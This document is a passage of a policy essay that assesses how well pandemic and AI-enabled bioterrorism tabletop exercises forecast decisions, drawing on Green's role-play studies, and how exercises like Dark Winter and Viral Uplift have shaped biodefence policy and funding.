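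Across the six conflicts, role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37%, and people using unaided judgement 28%, compared with 27% for choosing at random. Some game theorists replied that the conflicts didn't suit their methods, so Green added three of the kinds they had written about. He also dropped one of the original six, a drug company's decision about a dangerous product, because the company was not dealing with an opponent, although the game theorists had done very well on it. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

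| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
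| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 0.4%, the same as getting heads on eight coin tosses in a row. The most common answer among the role-playing groups was correct for seven of the conflicts, and the most common answer among the game theorists was correct for three. Green had also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each group to be, and their typical guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

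*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reports what are probably the strongest results for role-play as a way to predict decisions. Groups who played out nine conflicts against each other were right 60% of the time. Other participants tried to predict the same decisions by only imagining themselves in each party's position, which did not improve their accuracy. They included 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, whom the paper counted as experts. The benefit of role-play therefore seems to come from dealing with someone who has different aims.

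### Why the advantage may not carry over

Nobody plays the rival governments in Viral Uplift, so the players have to imagine what a rival would do, which is close to what *Role Thinking* found unhelpful. Green's results are encouraging for games with two opposing teams, like SIGMA, but give little reason to trust a single committee's guesses about its adversary. The abstract of *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* recommends role-playing mainly for conflicts between two parties responding to large changes. A pandemic response only partly fits that description, because the virus is not a negotiating party and much of the work is carrying out decisions rather than bargaining over them.

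Green's participants also chose from a short list of decisions, usually compiled by him or others after the real conflict was over, so the list always included the right answer or something close to it. A list of likely White House policies written in January 2020 would probably not have included sidelining the CDC, so players choosing from it could not have predicted that decision. Green calls for more research on unresolved conflicts.

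The conflicts Green used were new to the participants but of familiar kinds. Most adults have some idea of how a pay dispute goes, and students can act one out without special knowledge. No one has a similar idea of how a meeting about an AI company whose model helped to make a virus would go. The alternative methods would also be less accurate. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past cases were right 45% of the time, but an AI-enabled biological attack has no close past cases to compare. Role-play might therefore still be the best method available for such a crisis while being much less accurate than 62%.

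Only four of the 14 role-playing groups reached the actual outcome of the artists' protest, in which the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. Nine others settled on something similar, so the method had some value, but role-players seem more likely to find a reasonable compromise than to reproduce a government's unusual choice.

### What the table leaves out

Four differences between tabletop exercises and real crises could explain why players anticipate shortages better than they anticipate how leaders will act. In an exercise, the President may be absent, the players have nothing personal at stake, weeks pass in minutes, and everyone has come to cooperate. Green's results help in judging how much each difference matters.

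His students had no stake in the outcome either. None of them could lose a job or an election, yet they behaved enough like the real parties to predict what those parties would do. A game can therefore still be useful when its players have nothing at stake. The lack of stakes may matter more when players represent top leaders, who face unusual pressures. In 1964, President Johnson was assuring voters that he would never send American troops to fight a war in Asia, even as his officials studied how to escalate one. Someone playing Johnson in a game could change policy on Vietnam without having to explain the change to voters.

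Compressing time in an exercise probably hides weak points more than it distorts choices. If Clade X had spread its 20-month wait for a vaccine evenly over an eight-hour day, the 23 days between the first shipment of American test kits and the authorisation of alternatives would have taken about 18 minutes. In practice, designers jump from one briefing to the next, so a failure like that could fall entirely between two briefings. An operational drill would be a better way to find it.

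The lack of a responsive President and the cooperativeness of the participants are more serious problems for predicting decisions, because they leave out people who want something different. In Viral Uplift, participants make recommendations to a President who never answers. People who attend a pandemic exercise do so because they think pandemics are important. Unlike the players in Clade X, President Trump was dealing with an impeachment when the coronavirus emerged. In the third week of January 2020, he posted one reassuring tweet about the virus and around 40 about his impeachment, his rallies and defeating the Democrats.

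Designers could put some of this back without recruiting a president. They could give a few players private goals that conflict with the group's, such as protecting an agency's reputation or keeping bad news out of the papers until after an election. They could also begin the second turn by announcing that the President has rejected the committee's recommendation. The players would then have to decide what a department can do on its own authority, whether to argue again, and what to tell the public.

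## Sponsors, audiences and influence on policy

The SIGMA games were right about Vietnam but had little effect on policy. An exercise can also influence policy when the events in its scenario never occur, because officials who hear about it may spend money or change a law in response. This influence is hard to establish because governments rarely act for a single reason. Even when funding follows an exercise, showing that the exercise contributed requires checking what the government was already planning and whether any part of the new policy is hard to explain without the exercise.

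### 1998: an exercise, a novel and a budget

On 10 April 1998, a few weeks after the White House exercise about a hybrid of smallpox and the Marburg virus, President Clinton discussed biological warfare with a group of scientists. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) lists several cabinet members among the attendees, along with John Hamre, who later had the idea for Dark Winter. Early the next year Clinton asked Congress for $1.4 billion to defend against chemical and biological attack, as Russo reports in *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, says in *Finding the Right Balance against Bioterror* that part of the plan, a new two-year programme, would almost triple the health department's previous research effort and restart federal help for state and local public health.

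Many people in Washington were worried about biological terrorism before the exercise, although the sequence of events fits the story that the exercise exposed a weakness and the government paid to fix it. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, quotes a former product developer in the old US weapons programme who told a seminar in July 1995 that the only question was when and where terrorists would use biological weapons. Senate staff wrote much the same in March 1996. A U.S. Senate hearing record lists a consultation on anthrax vaccines dated 15 January 1998, two months before the exercise. When Clarke explained the threat at a Washington think tank, he pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, which had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and had tried biological weapons without success.

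The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) links the administration's fears to *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack on New York that had reached the top of Clinton's reading list. The novel and the exercise, both fictional, reached the White House at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

Wright gives some reason to think that the exercise mattered anyway. She interviewed nine people involved in the policy and found that officials disagreed seriously about how likely terrorists were to use biological weapons. They never resolved the disagreement, but by the end of Clinton's second term what she calls a "bandwagon" was rolling. Because officials disagreed, the March 1998 exercise could have changed some minds. I suspect spending would have risen without it, though perhaps later or by less. A historian could test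 this by comparing budget drafts from before and after the exercise.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox programme

Dark Winter had a dozen or so players, but Lakoff reports that more than a hundred observers watched it, including journalists, and that the organisers later used a video of the simulated outbreak in briefings. Those briefed included Vice President Dick Cheney; Tom Ridge, who led homeland security; and senior members of Congress. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, cites the exercise in the notes to Chapter 26 of his memoirs.

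In December 2002 President Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about half a million people against smallpox, and that states would offer the vaccine to a similar number of health workers. After playing the President in Dark Winter, Sam Nunn had told Congress that emergency workers would need the vaccine well before an attack, because nobody could expect them to expose themselves and their families without it.

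The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, came between the exercise and the programme. Brookings' *Chemical and Biological Weapons Prospects and Priorities After September 11* presents the administration's proposals as a response to the 11 September attacks. Ridge took up his homeland security post in October 2001, so his briefing probably also came after the attacks, when he would have wanted to know about bioterrorism even without the exercise.

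| Decision | What could explain it without Dark Winter | What Dark Winter may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Much more money for biodefence | The attacks and the anthrax letters | Probably little |
| Buying more smallpox vaccine | The government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and specialists had named smallpox as the main threat in 1999 | Urgency |
| Vaccinating health workers before any attack | Fear that Iraq had the virus, as the United States prepared to invade | Nunn's argument, already familiar to Congress |
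| A national programme of public health exercises | A general wish to prepare after 2001 | Hamre's testimony that the country needed "many more exercises" |

The coming war with Iraq better explains why the vaccination programme targeted smallpox, particularly since the programme included so many soldiers. The anthrax letters do not explain it, because anthrax is a different disease that needs different medicine. Dark Winter probably influenced policy mostly by making vaccination a familiar response. When officials became frightened of smallpox in late 2001, some had already seen what a vaccine shortage might look like and heard a respected former senator say whom to vaccinate first.

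The civilian half of the programme failed. Only about 40,000 health workers accepted the vaccine. The vaccine had known and occasionally serious side effects, nobody could say how likely an attack was, and no one found smallpox in Iraq after the invasion. Dark Winter had simulated a president without enough vaccine, but no player took the role of a nurse deciding in peacetime whether to be vaccinated. Leaders could therefore be persuaded by the exercise without learning that their plan might lack volunteers.

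### What became of the recent recommendations

According to a policy paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), every US administration since 1996 has issued a new plan for biological threats, but Congress has fully funded none of them and no administration has fully carried one out. The organisers of the Livermore workshop, CGSR (2026), assumed that strategies would now have to work with "fewer resources and authorities".

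| What the exercises called for | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| National AI safety and security institutes that also cover biology (Munich) | Some countries have institutes, but ten nations and the European Union had made commitments on this in 2024, before the exercise |
| A global platform for safeguards (Munich) | NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum exists, and the authors want more governments to support it |
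| Action at the step from digital design to physical DNA (Munich participants) | A bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not moved since January |
| Better disease surveillance (Viral Uplift) | Other organisations have recommended it too, but no new national system appears to have followed from the exercise |
| Playbooks (Viral Uplift) | No published federal plan appears to take them up |

No law or government plan appears to credit either exercise. This is weak evidence that Viral Uplift failed to influence policy, because RAND published it only in April 2026. RAND researchers have continued to work on the subject, but the nine strategies that Axios reported in August are still proposals that depend on governments, scientists and technology companies to act.

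If Congress paid for a surveillance network next year, it would be hard to tell whether Viral Uplift had influenced the decision, because the Belfer Center and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense want much the same thing. RAND's influence would be easier to see if the government adopted an idea that came mainly from the exercise, such as publishing a threshold at which it would act against a country building an AI-designed virus.

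### An official's view of what is missing

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, thinks the government still lacks such thresholds. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The National Security Advisor asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days.

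Panjabi advised him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person spread would change their minds. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unusual rise. Agreeing on the sign in advance kept them from overreacting, and it would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

Panjabi sees nothing similar for AI and biology. The accord that President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed in autumn 2026 is voluntary. It calls for internal monitoring and independent assessments, but mostly lets the companies choose the safeguards and decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes three triggers.

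| Trigger | What Panjabi says it requires |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators who test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA companies, remote laboratories and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers |

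The right-hand column mostly lists ways to notice a trigger or make misuse harder in advance. It leaves out what the President should do on the day an evaluator reports that a novice has succeeded. In 2023 Panjabi knew that sustained spread, had it occurred, would have led to a briefing and probably to a large order for vaccines. His AI triggers need planned responses too, and choosing them would mean answering the question about thresholds that Viral Uplift's players faced.

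After its 2021 Munich exercise, NTI recommended triggers for early action in a pandemic. Five years later, a former official is still asking for such triggers in a neighbouring field, which suggests that identifying a gap is much easier than getting a government to fill it. An exercise could help by giving players a draft list of triggers and then an ambiguous report, to see whether they keep to the list.

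### Who pays

Severance and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, and write that the 2025 Munich exercise and report would not have been possible without it. In RAND's October 2025 report on Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues list philanthropic gifts from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others, alongside RAND's income from operations. They say donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

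Shenk and colleagues name no funder on their web page summarising Viral Uplift. The RAND centre behind the Day After series says it pays for its work from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and RAND repeats that donors have no influence on findings. Viral Uplift's funding was therefore probably similar to Robot Insurgency's, though this does not establish which donors contributed.

Some of the gifts to RAND are public. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million, and its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.5 million, given in May 2025. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all three gifts at his discretion. The gift descriptions mention a training programme, a graduate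 school and research centres, but not the Day After games.

RAND as a whole gets most of its revenue from federal agencies rather than from these donors. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, with about 71% from federal agencies and about 19% from contributions and foundations combined. The philanthropic money matters because it pays for research that no client has commissioned, and RAND describes the Day After research as work it started on its own initiative.

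RAND's statement about influence may be accurate, but it covers only findings and recommendations. A donor who cares about catastrophic risks can affect the results earlier, by funding an exercise about an engineered pandemic rather than one about a chemical attack by a state that already has the weapons. Even if the players speak freely and the analysts report them honestly, the published work will then contain more about engineered pandemics than about chemical attacks. Open Philanthropy supported both the Munich exercise and RAND's series, so the fact that both address the subject is not independent evidence of its importance.

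Government money has a similar effect. Organisations that hold exercises seldom conclude that there should be fewer of them. After Hamre told Congress that the country needed more exercises, the CDC hired RAND to design and run them nationwide, which may have been a sensible decision.

Private sponsors can also buy access to senior people fairly cheaply. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that Atlantic Storm cost $250,000. For that sum, about $21,000 a player, its organisers got seven hours of attention from Madeleine Albright and 11 senior Europeans, as well as coverage in a national newspaper.

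### Do exercises manufacture urgency?

In the late 1990s, advocates of biodefence faced two obstacles. Military planners did not usually think of disease as a security matter, and many officials doubted that anyone would carry out a large biological attack. Advocates could not persuade these officials with statistics, because no such attack had ever happened. Lakoff argues that Dark Winter helped make bioterrorism count as a national security threat by letting officials experience a simulated attack. In Lakoff's account, the exercise also taught people from different professions to see the problem as the same kind of emergency, one that called for stockpiles, tracking systems and plans for coordination.

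The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi describes a related development at RAND in *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005). Because nobody had fought a nuclear war, combat experience counted for less in planning one, and civilian analysts who had simulated many could claim to know as much as generals. The same could happen with AI-enabled pandemics. No official has managed one, so an organisation that has simulated one ten times may seem experienced, even though all of its experience comes from scenarios it wrote itself.

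The organisers can reply that they never hid their purpose. Dark Winter's designers said they wanted to raise awareness among senior security experts and to "catalyze actions that would improve prevention and response strategies". RAND also says openly that its simulations are meant to prepare policymakers. Educating people who may one day have to make these decisions is a legitimate aim. A future cabinet member who learns from an exercise what a quarantine involves may later save lives, even if the scenario was unlikely.

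I find this reply convincing for the players, who know they are in a game and can question the briefer, but less so for people who learn about the exercise second-hand. At a congressional hearing, a committee chairman watched the Dark Winter video and said he felt as if he had been in the middle of a movie. He asked his staff how the government had finally got the epidemic under control, and they told him it had not.

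He might have reacted differently if he had known how the designers chose how fast the disease spread. Lakoff writes that they looked at 34 European smallpox outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and took their rate from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that rate because it would produce a growing crisis, not because it was the most likely.

Organisations that want a policy can easily turn such an assumption into a finding. The Heritage Foundation's *Microbes and Mass Casualties* says that the March 1998 exercise "predicted" thousands of deaths. But the scenario's writers had chosen the virus and the lack of a cure, so they had largely decided in advance that many people would die. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist who had directed RAND's research on political violence, complained in 1999 that threat assessments built on worst cases could be "dramatic, emotionally powerful, compelling,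 but analytically feeble".

Detail makes the problem worse. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Other forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion gave them a reason to expect the break. But a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

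A pandemic scenario contains many such details. Suppose an attack requires a group that wants a pandemic, trained virologists, a way to buy materials unnoticed, a virus that works, and a release before the police arrive. Even if each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only about 3% of the time. But a listener who has heard how the group posed as a start-up may find the story more believable than a bare statement that terrorists might cause a pandemic.

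Wright cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the 20th century, which found only 27 substantiated cases involving terrorist organisations. Most of those groups had only possessed an agent, tried to get one, threatened to use one or shown interest. Five had used or tried to use one, and only the Rajneeshee attack in Oregon is known to have harmed anybody.

Past cases may be a poor guide if the technology has changed. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, accepts that the fears after 2001 were exaggerated and that terrorists made only crude, low-lethality weapons. It argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists make pathogens that earlier militants could not. It also finds today's warnings more credible because they come from the AI industry rather than politicians. The second argument deserves less weight because AI companies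 know their models well but also have commercial reasons to describe them as powerful.

Organisers could measure how much a wargame's fictional scenario persuades players. Before the first briefing, each player could privately write down the chance of a deliberate AI-enabled pandemic in the next ten years, then do so again at the end. If the typical estimate rose from 1% to 5% in a group that had learned nothing new about real attackers or real AI models, the scenario would have caused the increase.
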